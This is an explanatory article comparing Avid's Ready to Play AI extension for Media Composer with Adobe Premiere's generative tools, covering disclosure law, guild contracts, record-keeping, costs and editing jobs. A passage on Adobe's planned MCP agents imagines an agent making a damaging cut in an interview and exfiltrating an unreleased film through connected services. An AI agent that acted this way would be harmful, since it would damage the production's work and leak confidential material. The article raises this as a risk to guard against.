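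Avid's launch page for Ready to Play mentions neither SynthID nor Content Credentials. Credentials could also be lost at several points in Media Composer. The program may convert the generated clip on import and will almost certainly convert it on export. According to Avid's *Media Composer v2026.8 ReadMe*, it can export its DNx format in MOV and MP4 files at a choice of colour depths, and each of these exports writes a new file.

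The production can export a short sequence containing a clip with credentials and open the result in a C2PA checker to see whether they survived. The test takes a few minutes, and until someone has done it, it's safest to assume the credentials are lost.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides the duty to disclose between the company that supplies an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Suppliers have to mark generated video in a form that machines can detect, for example with SynthID. Users have to tell people when they publish a *deepfake*.

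The Act defines that word broadly, as generated or altered video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The harbour shot resembles an existing place, and the director kept it because it looks authentic, so it probably meets the definition if a documentary presents it as the town. An invented harbour in a drama probably falls outside the definition because it resembles no real place.

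The rule is also lighter when a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work. The user only has to disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. A line in the end credits seems a reasonable way to do that in a feature film, but much less so in a documentary, whose viewers take the picture as evidence.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act that summer gave suppliers of systems already on sale until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, but it didn't postpone the user's duty to disclose deepfakes. Both duties now apply, and they can also apply to productions based outside the EU when people in the EU use the output.

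### Awards, streamers and unions

A feature film with the same five seconds has fewer problems with facts and more with contracts.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences addressed AI in its Oscar rules in April 2025. Under those rules, generative tools neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination, and voters are to consider how central a human was to the creative work. A generated harbour therefore wouldn't disqualify a film. The Academy revises its rules every year, so a producer needs the edition for the year of entry.

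Netflix's guidance is stricter and covers this case almost exactly. In August 2025 it told producers that they could generally use generative AI after informing their Netflix contact, provided they met a set of conditions. For instance, the output must not copy identifiable features of protected work, and the tool must not store or train on the production's material. The generated material must also be temporary and not part of the final deliverables. Netflix wants producers to get written approval before using anything that stays in the finished programme.

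The harbour shot met that condition on the Friday of the screening. It stopped meeting it once it stayed in the film, probably without anyone deciding to keep it. A producer who finds the shot a week before delivery has to ask permission for something already in the film. It is better to ask at *picture lock*, when the director agrees to make no further changes to the edit and there is still time to replace a shot.

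The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on synthetic material in its 2023 contract with the American studios. A *synthetic performer* is a generated figure that gives the impression of a real actor but isn't recognisable as any particular person. A studio that wants to use one in place of a human performer covered by the contract must notify the union and bargain over it. A generated shot of an empty quay doesn't trigger this requirement, but it might if the prompt added a fisherman who walks up and greets the camera.

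The contract also generally requires an actor's consent before a studio digitally alters a performance, unless the scene remains substantially as scripted, performed and recorded. Removing a microphone from behind an actor should fit that exception, but using Modify Video to make the actor cry would not.

The Writers Guild's 2023 agreement bars studios from treating AI as a writer and requires them to tell writers when they hand over generated text. A silent shot of a harbour involves no writing, but a placeholder with two fishermen talking may come with generated dialogue. Muting the clip avoids using that dialogue. The two agreements were due to expire in May and June 2026, so a production starting now needs to read the contracts that replaced them.

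### Documentary and news

The fishing town film is a documentary, so a viewer who sees a harbour before an interview with the harbour master will assume it is his. The generated shot has the right sheds, but the dawn and the movements of the boats and gulls are invented, and they would be even if the harbour looked exactly like the real one.

The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary producers who specialise in archive material, published guidelines on generated footage in 2024. The guidelines don't ban it, but the group asks film-makers to use real sources where possible, avoid passing off invented material as a record, and tell the audience what is synthetic. It also recommends a cue sheet listing the film's generated material, much as productions already list their music.

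After the April demonstration of Avid's prototype, Streaming Media's reporter wondered whether video should carry something like a nutrition label, giving the shares of real and generated imagery. That would work badly here. Five seconds of a ninety-minute film is 0.09%, so the label would reassure viewers without telling them the important fact, that the opening view of the town is invented. It would be more honest to put a caption over the shot or to use the drizzly footage instead.

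Altered footage needs a separate judgement. Removing the microphone from the interview takes out the crew's own equipment and, if the checks go well, leaves the harbour master's words and face unchanged. Many documentary makers would accept that, as they accept cropping. Removing a rival's boat from the quay would use the same function and almost the same prompt, but it would change what viewers learn about the town.

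News organisations often set stricter limits. The Associated Press, which supplies video to broadcasters around the world, issued standards in 2023 that forbid using generative AI to add or remove any element of its photographs, video or audio. Under that rule, an editor couldn't use generative AI to remove a microphone from a shot. This makes sense for an agency, because its customers can't inspect each change and have to trust all of its footage equally.

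The BBC requires human editorial oversight of AI and openness with its audience. A much older BBC principle is that viewers should be able to recognise a reconstruction. An unlabelled stand-in shot of a harbour would break that principle whether a model generated it or a crew filmed it in another town.

### The records a production needs

Most of these rules depend on someone knowing which shots a model made. A watermark may confirm that a model made a shot, but it won't include the prompt or the date. The production needs a record of every generated or altered clip from the day it enters the bin.

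| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A clip name that begins with "GEN" | Finding the shot before delivery |
| Model, version and date | Checking which of Google's terms applied |
| The full prompt | Showing that nobody asked for a protected character or style |
| The source frame or clip, with its timecode | Claiming rights in the original, and rebuilding the shot |
| The owner of the billing account | Knowing who can claim on Google's indemnity |
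| Changes that people made afterwards | Supporting a copyright claim |
| Each place where the shot appears in the film | Captions, credits and the cue sheet |
| Who approved it, and when | Answering the streamer or broadcaster |

Media Composer can hold all of this, but Avid doesn't say that Ready to Play fills it in. The launch page doesn't mention saving the prompt, source frame or model name with the finished clip. Adobe's Premiere does save the prompt and reference frames. Avid (2026) says that its cloud library, Content Core, brings together rights information and other data, but a small documentary may not have it.

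So the editor has to keep the record by hand. PremiumBeat's tutorial *Part 1* explains that Media Composer lets users add their own columns to a bin. An assistant editor would need a minute or two per clip to fill in columns for the prompt, model and source. At picture lock, the assistant can list every clip in the sequence and look for names that begin with "GEN".

This check misses shots inside a *mixdown*, a single new clip that editors often make from a finished stretch of a sequence so that it plays more smoothly. The new clip has its own name and no link to the shots inside it. If the opening of the film has become "Opening v7", a search for "GEN" will miss the harbour shot, so the assistant has to search the sequence from before the mixdown.

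## How Adobe Premiere offers the same functions

Avid released Ready to Play during Adobe's MAX conference in Miami Beach. By then, Adobe had been shipping a different design in Premiere for two months.

Premiere's Generative Media Tool creates video and sound at a chosen point on the timeline. According to Adobe's *Generate and create directly in your timeline with new AI-powered innovations* (2026), the company released Generate Video and Generate Sound Effects on 8 September, while Generate Soundscape and Generate Music were still in beta. Stout's *Adobe MAX 2026 Premiere updates*, from November, lists all four functions without a beta label, so the last two have probably left beta.

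### The missing harbour in Premiere

Suppose the fishing town film is a Premiere project with a five-second gap before the interview. The editor picks the Generative Media Tool and drags across the gap. This marks a range that the editor can move, trim and snap into place like a clip, according to Digital Production's *Adobe Puts a Prompt Layer Across Pro Video* (2026). A small task bar opens beside the range for the prompt, the model and any reference frames.

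The editor takes the reference frames from the timeline or from the window that plays the sequence. Premiere already has the sequence's shape and settings and selects the nearest options the model supports, which don't always match exactly. For example, Veo makes clips of four, six or eight seconds, so an editor filling a five-second gap has to generate a six-second clip and trim it.

The finished clip appears in the gap. Digital Production warns that reference frames supply visual context but don't guarantee correct geography or continuity, so the clip can still show the lighthouse on the wrong side of the quay.

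Premiere can also generate the sound of the gulls. The editor types a description of the sound and, if the timing matters, records a rough vocal imitation for the model to follow. Generate Soundscape analyses up to 15 seconds of video and returns two tracks of background sound and two of effects, with four versions of each. None of Ready to Play's three functions is for making sound alone.

### The microphone and the unlogged footage

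An editor could remove the boom microphone with Adobe's Generative Remove, which was still in beta in November. According to Stout, the editor masks the object, tracks it through the shot and clicks Remove. This is closer to the compositor's method than to Avid's written instruction, so it may be less likely to alter the harbour master's face, but it may also leave the microphone's shadow on the wall.

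Adobe also lets users edit video with written instructions, but in Firefly, its separate application for generative work. Adobe lists Runway's Aleph 2.0 as a Firefly model for changing a video from a prompt.

For the hundred hours of unlogged footage, Premiere has offered a visual search since April 2025 that analyses clips on the editor's own computer. The editor can look for a gull without sending the footage to anyone, so this function is much easier to get approved under a studio's security rules than Analyze Video. Unlike Analyze Video, however, it doesn't produce a log of written descriptions that a producer can read and an assistant can correct.

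### Timeline or bin

Premiere puts a generated clip straight into the sequence and keeps a copy in a bin called Generation history, whereas in Ready to Play the clip goes only into a bin. Adobe's browser-based Firefly video editor has a design similar to Avid's. The user drags the result from a panel to the timeline, according to Adobe's *Generate videos using Google’s Veo video generation models*.

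Generating a shot in place saves perhaps half a minute per attempt. It also lets the editor judge the shot alongside the ones before and after it. A harbour shot that looks fine alone may be too bright next to a dim office.

The drawback is that nobody has to decide to put the clip in the film. *Adobe MAX 2026* (Beier, 2026) suggests using generated shots to agree on timings, then passing those timings to the camera, VFX and sound teams. Beier adds that somebody still has to replace the placeholder before it becomes "a permanent resident". Avid's extra step of cutting the clip in by hand is a fairly weak safeguard against this, since the editor can forget to replace it just as easily.

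Premiere does more than Media Composer to help people find generated clips later. It puts an AI badge on each one, and clicking the badge reopens the prompt, settings and reference frames. Digital Production reports that this also works for a colleague who receives the project. In Media Composer, an assistant may have to type the same details into a bin column.

### One model maker or several

In September, Premiere's menu of video models included Adobe's own Firefly Video, Google's Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Runway Gen-4.5. Adobe also named Luma as a supplier, and it calls other companies' models *partner models*. Ready to Play offers only Google's models.

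Both programs can therefore depend on Google for the same shot. If Avid's extension supports Veo 3.1, an editor could generate much the same harbour shot in either program. Both companies are also strengthening their ties to Google. TV Tech's *Adobe Upgrades Creative Suite* (2026) reports that Adobe is adding Google's latest models to its tools, and Avid is building Google's data service BigQuery into its post-production systems.

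With one supplier, a producer has one set of terms to read and one company to ask how long it keeps the footage. A studio that approves Google for a film has approved all, or nearly all, of the models in Ready to Play. But the extension has no other company's model to try if Google's filters block the child with the fishing rod, or if Google raises a price or retires a model the team has learned to use.

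A Premiere editor can switch from Veo to Kling in a few seconds, which may worry a studio's lawyer. Kling belongs to the Chinese company Kuaishou, and Runway is defending the lawsuit over scraped YouTube videos. A production has to clear each model separately, so the editor needs a list of permitted models before choosing one.

The choice of models also depends on the user's country and subscription. In July, Adobe said that some models were open only to individual users while it reviewed them for business plans. If that still holds, a freelancer with an individual plan may have more models to choose from than a client with a business plan.

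Customers can use models from several companies but still depend on Adobe, because it chooses which models to offer. Adobe provides other companies' models "solely as a convenience" and can drop one at any time. Digital Production describes Adobe as a "model broker" that simplifies the editor's work while handling the accounting itself.

### Credits or a Google bill

In Premiere, generation uses credits from the customer's Adobe subscription, and the task bar shows how many credits it will use before the editor clicks Generate. Ready to Play charges the cost to the customer's own Google account, and Avid's launch page doesn't mention a price display in the extension.

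Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ* classes partner models as premium features, which use more credits. The published rates go out of date quickly. In 2025, Adobe charged 100 credits a second for silent 720p video from Veo 3, or 800 for an eight-second clip. In *Unlimited?*, the Firefly subscriber cambuston (2026) reported a charge of about 400 credits per video for Veo 3.1. At that rate, ten attempts at the harbour would use 4,000 credits. It's hard to compare this with Google's charge of $16 for ten silent eight-second clips, because the price of a credit depends on the plan.

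Credits do help a small production avoid an unexpectedly large bill, because when the monthly allowance runs out, the editor has to wait for the next month or buy more. Charges on a Google account can continue until somebody notices, unless the customer has set a limit.

Large broadcasters may prefer Avid's arrangement. A company that has negotiated prices, storage rules and a processing region with Google can use its own Google account with Ready to Play, although it should check which of those terms apply to the extension. It can't bring that agreement to Premiere, because Adobe states that a customer's contracts with a model's maker do not apply inside Adobe's applications, even if the model is the same.

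### Assurances that change with the model

Adobe promises that neither it nor its partners will train models on a customer's prompts, footage or reference frames, whichever model the editor picks. Adobe requires the model's developer or host to agree to this by contract.

The two products differ in their protection against copyright claims. Adobe trains Firefly on licensed and public domain material and calls it commercially safe. It offers an indemnity for some Firefly output, but Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025) limits this to listed features and to customers whose agreement links to that list.

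Adobe (2026) excludes partner models from the Firefly indemnity. Separate contract terms, Adobe's *PSLT* (2026), cover output from certain partner models, but generally only for products whose terms refer to them. Models still in beta or preview don't qualify.

| Model the editor picks | Who may cover a copyright claim | What the producer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly, in Premiere | Adobe | The plan, and whether the feature is on Adobe's list |
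| A partner model on Adobe's coverage list | Adobe | The exact version, and whether the product's terms include the coverage |
| Any other partner model in Premiere | Nobody, under these two Adobe schemes | Whether the production can accept the risk |
| A Google model, in Ready to Play | Google | Google's list and conditions |

Adobe's coverage for partner models lists patents, copyright, moral rights and "similar rights". Its 2024 terms for Firefly also listed trademarks, publicity and privacy, which would help if a generated boat carried a real company's logo. However, the same terms excluded claims that arise from modifying the output or combining it with other material, which is nearly all that editing involves (Adobe, 2024). A claim about the clip exactly as Firefly made it might still qualify, but a producer relying on Adobe's indemnity should get written confirmation of what the current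 contract covers.

Adobe therefore covers only some models on some plans, and an editor can lose that coverage by choosing a different model from a menu. A production using Ready to Play has only one company's conditions to check, though they are no easier to meet than Adobe's.

### An outside agent in the project

Adobe's software agent, AI Assistant, can already work on a Premiere project. In June, Adobe (2026) said that the assistant could sort material into bins, rename clips in batches, identify interview questions, add markers and assemble a "working starting point". In November, Adobe (2026) added that it could apply effects to every clip in a sequence and adjust colour and exposure throughout. These functions are closer than anything in Ready to Play to what Google's Anil Jain promised Avid's customers in April, though the assistant is still in beta.

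Adobe next plans to let agents from other companies, such as Claude or ChatGPT, work with Premiere through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Under MCP, a program gives the agent a list of operations it can request, with the information each one needs. For example, an agent might request the clips in a bin, then request that Premiere place three of them in a sequence. Premiere carries out each operation and returns the result, which the agent uses to choose its next request.

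Adobe's agent will change the native project file on the user's computer, and the bins and sequences will remain editable. Adobe has only previewed the agent so far, and EconoTimes' *Adobe Previews Local AI Agents for Four Creative Cloud Apps* (2026) reports that a private beta is planned for early 2027.

Ready to Play gives an agent no such access. Adobe's design could save far more time, particularly on jobs like renaming 1,200 clips, but it also gives the editor more to check. An editor can undo an unwanted cut in an editable sequence, but only after finding it. If an agent shortens forty pauses in the harbour master's interview, thirty-nine of the changes may be improvements while one removes the silence after his brother's name. It would be safer to give the agent a duplicate of the sequence and compare the two afterwards.

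Working locally doesn't necessarily keep the film private either. Most such agents rely on a model that runs on another company's servers, so whatever the agent reads from the project may go there. Adobe gives the example of an agent that takes a brief from Google Docs, works on the project and shares the result in Slack. That could be very convenient for an advertisement, but on an unreleased film it would give the agent both access to the film and a way to send it out.

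### What needs a side-by-side test

The companies' own pages show where each program puts a generated clip, whose models it offers, who bills the user and what an agent may do, but not which program generates better video.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the same job in both Premiere and Media Composer. ProVideo Coalition tested only Premiere's beta and had mixed results. Even with reference frames, the reviewer found it difficult to get something truly useful, and expected the sound effects to help many editors more. All the video came back as MP4 files with H.264 compression. Adobe's staff said that better formats depended partly on the model makers, which suggests that switching between the two programs won't fix the limited colour information.

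A fair test would use the same Veo version, still and prompt in both programs, if Avid's extension supports that version. Any consistent difference would then come from how each program prepares the request, for instance by shrinking the still or adding words to the prompt.

It would also need more attempts than most reviewers make. Suppose five of ten clips from Premiere are usable, and three of ten from Media Composer. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is

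*√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = 0.21*

or 21 points, so chance could easily explain it. With a hundred attempts in each program, the error falls to about 7 points, and the same difference would mean something. The Media Composer half would cost $160 at Google's rate for silent 1080p clips from Veo.

The microphone needs a separate test. The tester would run the same ten seconds of interview through Generative Remove and Modify Video, convert both results to the same format and subtract each from the original. The difference should be close to black wherever the program did not change the picture. If the harbour master's face is visible in the difference, the program has changed his face.

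## What the evidence says about editors' work

Avid published results from a survey of 120 editors when it launched Ready to Play. Stout reports that, among those who use AI daily or weekly, 98% agreed that AI is most valuable when it enhances creative intent, 76% said it had helped them work faster, and more than 80% wanted it built into the tools they already use.

In September, Avid had released other results covering everyone it asked, 79% of whom used AI in their work, most commonly for transcription (60%). Avid also reported that 87% thought AI most valuable when it helps them achieve their creative intentions more efficiently, 76% said its best use is to free time for storytelling, and 63% wanted tighter integration with their existing workflow. This 76% is separate from the 76% in November's results, which is about speed.

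### One survey of Avid's own customers

Avid's results and those in *好萊塢剪輯師近八成已導入 AI 自動聽打與降噪成主力工具* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from the week of the launch, almost certainly come from the same survey. Both have 120 respondents and give 60% for transcription. The news report puts the share of AI users at 77.5%, or 93 people, and Avid puts it at 79%, or 95 people, so the difference comes from how two editors were counted.

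In September, Avid said it had surveyed users of its software in the second quarter of 2026. In November, it credited a partnership with American Cinema Editors (ACE), and 林 describes all 120 respondents as ACE editors. Both descriptions could be true if ACE helped Avid reach members who use its software. ACE is an honorary society, not a union, with more than 1,500 members (American Cinema Editors, 2026).

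This way of choosing people affects the results. The sample is unlikely to include editors who have switched to another program or left the trade for lack of work. An honorary society consists mostly of established editors, so the survey probably includes few of the assistants who do most of the logging. People who are curious about AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it.

If the 120 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 79% would be about 7 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in who was picked. Any error from surveying the wrong people would be additional and could easily matter more here.

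The November figures are less certain still, because neither Stout nor 林 gives the number of daily and weekly users. The 98% figure implies that there were at least 40, since in a smaller group a single person who disagreed would bring it down to 97% or less. There were at most about 95, the number who use AI at all. So between about 30 and 72 frequent users said AI made them faster, which is a quarter to three-fifths of everyone Avid asked.

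Stout points out that the November figures leave out less frequent users, whose answers would have been more interesting. Their answers to one question can be estimated from the September release, which reports 87% agreement about creative intent across the whole group. If half the respondents were frequent users, only about three-quarters of the rest agreed.

The statement is also hard to disagree with. An editor who thinks AI is nearly useless could still agree that it would be *most* valuable when it served the editor's intentions. The answer shows what editors want from AI, but not whether they are getting it.

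The questions about particular tasks are more informative. According to 林, 55% used AI to clean up sound and 39.2% to find shots, but only 7.5%, or nine people, were interested in having it assemble shots or produce a rough cut. Ready to Play does not offer the two most common uses, transcription and sound cleanup. Analyze Video is designed for finding shots, so it is the function with the clearest support in Avid's data.

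### Whether the work gets faster

Editors who report working faster with AI may actually be working slower. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster. Programming differs from editing, and the tools have improved enormously since, but the trial is a good reason to time editors' work rather than rely on their estimates.

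The time saved also depends on what counts as finished work. Suppose an assistant on the fishing town film needs eight minutes to log a five-minute clip by hand, five to watch it and three to type. The 1,200 clips would take 160 hours. If Analyze Video writes the descriptions and the assistant watches every clip to correct them, at six minutes each, the job takes 120 hours, a saving of 25%. If the assistant checks only 60 clips, at eight minutes each, it takes eight hours, a saving of 95%. The software is equally fast in both cases, so nearly all of the extra saving comes from not watching the footage, even though the descriptions are known to leave things out.

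Records of use are better evidence than recollections, though they still don't measure time. MarketScale's *State of B2B Video Editing*, a business video company's account of its own work, counts at least one AI tool in 4,358 of 11,661 videos (37.4%). Apparently 137 of 146 editors had used one. So almost every editor can be an "AI user" while most videos contain no AI work, and Avid's 79% may hide a similar gap. Corporate videos are also very different from feature films.

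Documentary makers were more cautious in a survey not run by a software company. In the preliminary results of the International Documentary Association's *Filmmaker Survey Generative AI and Documentary Film* (2025), 64% of respondents intended to use generative AI for writing proposals, 64% for researching a topic and 47% for visualising scenes before filming. Most did not intend to use it for composing a score (79%), writing a script (66%) or recording narration (64%). Create Video could help them visualise scenes, but keeping a generated shot in the film is closer to the uses most did not intend.

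Adobe, which also sells AI tools, found that 86% of creative workers called AI positive for their work and 38% used it daily. But when Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* grouped people by their attitudes, the largest group, at 41%, fell between enthusiasm and scepticism, as people can find a tool useful and still worry about its effect on their trade.

### Fewer jobs and fewer productions

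According to a Duke University policy page, Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026.

AI can't explain most of that fall. The period starts before ChatGPT's release and includes the 2023 writers' and actors' strikes and deep spending cuts by streaming companies. Productions have also moved to places with better tax breaks. These figures cover the whole trade, from carpenters to camera crews, so they are weak evidence about editing rooms.

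The Motion Picture Editors Guild, which is Local 700 of the film and theatre crews' union IATSE, has spent much of this year working on tax policy. CineMontage (2026), the Guild's magazine, reports that a delegation went to Sacramento in April to lobby for a California tax incentive for post-production. Austin Scott, an out-of-work picture editor who now makes a living from illustration, drew the images for the campaign. A tax credit would help editors whose work has moved to another state much more than those whose work is now done by software.

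Total employment can't separate the two causes, because it is a product:

*jobs = number of productions × staff per production*

If productions fall by 30% and each one hires 10% fewer people in the editing room, jobs fall by 37%, to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of what they were. The total alone doesn't show how much of the drop AI caused. Finding its share would require comparing similar productions before and after the tools arrived, and counting how many weeks they paid each kind of worker. A fall in the number of assistants per editor would be especially useful evidence, since a shortage of productions should affect both assistants and editors.

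Catoline's *Facing the Future*, an article for the Guild's magazine, quotes the sound editor Matt Klimek on a large drop in bookings for the mixers who re-record actors' dialogue in a studio. Software that repairs bad location sound would reduce bookings, but so would a shortage of films. The Guild's technology committee thought mergers among the studios and streaming companies had contributed more to the general slowdown than AI had.

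Individual editors expect worse to come. For a 2024 New York Times article, republished by Artdaily as *Will AI upend white collar work?*, a reporter interviewed a dozen editors and other craftspeople, and almost all thought AI had begun to displace them or soon could. Thomas R. Moore, a television editor for more than forty years, usually spent about a week and a half on the first cut of an episode and two to three weeks on changes. He feared that an AI first cut would remove a third of his working days, which fits that schedule. Ready to Play can't make a first cut, and only nine of Avid's 120 respondents showed an interest in software that could, but the people who pay for editing may be more interested.

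### Work that assistants do

AI affects some jobs in an editing room much more than others. In 2023, the Guild's committee went through every occupation the union represents. Catoline reports that the committee considered loggers and transcribers badly exposed, and dialogue editors at high risk. It expected interpreting notes from directors and producers to remain mostly human work.

Assistant editors are somewhere in the middle. They match sound to picture, sort clips, prepare material for the sound department and build *string-outs*, in which all the usable shots for a scene run one after another. Many also make rough versions of visual effects. The table lists such tasks alongside Avid's tools.

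| Task | Who usually does it | Avid's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Syncing sound and picture | Assistant | Ready to Edit, previewed |
| Transcribing and aligning dialogue | Assistant or transcriber | PhraseFind and ScriptSync, available; Ready to Edit, previewed |
| Organising bins | Assistant | Ready to Edit, previewed |
| Describing footage | Assistant or logger | Analyze Video, available |
| Removing an object for a temporary version | Assistant or VFX editor | Modify Video, available |
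| First pass through a conversation filmed by several cameras | Editor or assistant | Multicam Auto Cut, available |
| Choosing performances and shaping the story | Editor | None of these |

Multicam Auto Cut comes closest to editing. Avid included it in the September version of Media Composer, separately from Ready to Play. It chooses the camera based on who is speaking and cuts where speech starts and stops. An editor can change the result afterwards. If two cameras had filmed the harbour master and his wife, the function would presumably stay on him as he named his brother and leave out her glance at the door.

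These tasks are also how many people become editors. An assistant who logs a hundred hours of footage learns what good coverage looks like, and then sees which four minutes the editor keeps. According to an essay published by the International Documentary Association, documentary editing has always begun with long days of watching as meaning slowly emerges, but editors increasingly meet their footage "after and through AI".

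Automation could help assistants too. Few people learn much from matching sound files after they have done hundreds, and Catoline suggests that assistants might spend the time they save on creative work with their editor. They might equally spend it managing vast amounts of metadata. The move from film to digital editing in the 1990s is a discouraging precedent, because productions started shooting more footage each day and the workload grew.

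### What Ready to Edit would automate

Ready to Edit would take over more of this work than Ready to Play does. According to Avid's September announcement, editors will use written instructions to sync media, transcribe and align dialogue, and organise a project's bins. In November, Creamer described Ready to Edit as "upcoming".

On the fishing town film, the camera and the sound recorder are separate machines, so each interview arrives as a silent or poor-sounding picture file and a good sound file. If both machines recorded the same timecode, matching them is easy. If they didn't, software can compare the camera's rough sound *a* with the recorder's sound *b*, slide one along the other, and keep the shift *τ* that gives the largest value of

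*Σ a(t) · b(t + τ)*

The sum is highest when the same words line up. Editing programs have offered this matching for years, but an assistant editor still has to start it, deal with the failures and put the results in the right place. An agent could do all of those steps from one request, such as "sync Tuesday's interviews, transcribe them and make a bin for each person".

Ready to Play handles one selected job at a time and returns a new clip or a description. Ready to Edit would reorganise the project itself over many steps. Their effects on employment also differ. A generated shot of a harbour mostly replaces a captioned black screen, which nobody was paid much to make, whereas Ready to Edit would take on syncing and sorting, which productions pay assistants to do every day.

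Mistakes would also spread further. An editor will notice if an agent attaches the wrong sound to an interview, because the lips won't match. But if the agent files twelve clips of one boat under another boat's name, the editor may never open them.

Avid calls Avid Assist, its tool for coordinating AI agents, "governed agentic orchestration" and says it keeps teams in control of automation. Someone will have to decide which agents may change a project and check what they did, and an assistant editor who knows the project is the obvious choice. That could be a better job than syncing footage, but a production may need only one person to do it.

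### Avid's case, and what editors make of it

Avid argues that Ready to Play keeps "every editorial decision in human hands". The argument is sound for this product because the extension does not change the sequence. Avid also told TechRadar, in *Avid's new Google partnership brings agentic AI to the editing suite*, that editors will find useful material sooner and spend less time organising media before they can be creative.

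Avid has been just as open about saving labour. In their April announcement, Avid and Google Cloud said they aimed to turn editing from "a mostly manual process" into an AI-assisted one. In the Miami Herald's *Hollywood editors get new AI tool*, Avid's chief executive, Wellford Dillard, said Hollywood's main bottleneck was the manual labour of editing and managing thousands of hours of footage. In the same article, Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor of information studies at UCLA, doubted that this kind of AI would be used only for mechanical tasks, because editors work with a story in mind and don't just carry out steps.

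The launch reports by Creamer and Stout quote no editor who had used the extension. The closest thing to a reaction came that same week from Molly Shock, an Emmy-nominated editor whom 林 quotes on AI tools in general. Shock says software that recognises people and finds shots leaves more time to refine the work. But Shock also attributes editors' growing acceptance of AI tools to the shrinking job market, where people have to adapt or be weeded out. Shock adds that editors want a say in the rules so they don't become mere software operators.

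Shock's explanation suggests that some of the 95 editors behind Avid's 79% may use AI because they like it, and others because they're afraid of looking out of date when the next job comes up. 林 also reports that ethics, copyright and data security account for about half of the resistance among respondents. Better pictures from Veo or Omni would not remove those objections.

### Why control does not settle the number of jobs

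Suppose the fishing town film has money for one editor and two assistants for twenty weeks. The assistants' work comes to forty weeks, and new tools save 40% of it, or sixteen weeks. The producer can keep both assistants and let them cut scenes, or keep one for the whole job and the other for only four weeks. The editor makes every cut either way, so Avid's promise holds, but under the second option an assistant loses sixteen weeks' pay.

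Dillard's answer is that cheaper work leads to more of it. In the article that the Miami Herald carried, he called demand for content "almost insatiable" and hoped that studios would produce more within the same budgets. This could protect jobs, but the arithmetic is demanding. If tools save a share *s* of the editing labour on each film, and that labour makes up a share *c* of the film's cost, the same total budget pays for 1 / (1 − *cs*) times as many films. Total editing work then becomes

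*(1 − s) / (1 − cs)*

times what it was. With *c* at 10% and *s* at 20%, a studio that made 100 films can now afford 102, while the amount of editing work falls by about 18%. Keeping all the editors busy would take 125 films. Savings on editing alone can't pay for those, because editing is a small part of what a film costs.

Editors will fare better if studios spend the savings on editing. In McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production*, a studio executive says that cheaper visual effects have historically made films look better rather than cost less, because the studio reinvests the money. Similarly, a director who can see six versions of the opening may well ask for all six. AI could also make filming cheaper, or allow small companies to make films they couldn't afford before, and either would create more editing work. These effects don't depend on who uses the AI tools in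 Media Composer.

### What the union's contract covers

IATSE's current agreement with the studios runs for three years from August 2024 and covers about 50,000 craftspeople, mostly around Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). The article that Artdaily republished reports that the agreement has no minimum staffing rule like the one the writers won, and that studios can require employees to use any AI system. A studio can therefore tell an editor on a union production to use Ready to Play.

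ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* quotes the union's assurance on the main protection, which is that no employee has to provide AI prompts in a way that would displace an employee covered by the agreement. This might help an assistant who is told to write logging instructions so that the studio can dismiss a colleague. It is much harder to apply when the studio hires one assistant instead of two for its next series, because nobody loses an existing job.

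Under the agreement, workers who use their own AI system on a job can also receive a rental fee for it, as sound recordists do for their equipment, according to Bleeding Cool. Catoline reports that the Guild helped win a clause protecting members from liability for AI use as long as they follow the studio's policies. The clause should cover an editor who uploads an unreleased scene with the studio's permission, but probably not one who does so without it.

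Union leaders said they couldn't get a ban. Cathy Repola, who then ran the Guild, told members that if they all refused to use AI, studios would make their productions abroad. IATSE's president, Matthew Loeb, urged them to become the experts so the work would stay within the union's jurisdiction. Members approved the agreement with more than 85% support. They were also voting on pay, and IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024) lists increases in minimum wages of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over the three years.

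The Editors Guild is preparing for its next round of contract talks. Its *Contract 2027* page lists meetings with members from September to November 2026, including two for assistant editors, and names a five-person committee on AI. The second meeting for assistant editors took place on 4 November, six days before Avid released Ready to Play. Ready to Edit may be on sale by the time the current agreement ends in the summer of 2027.
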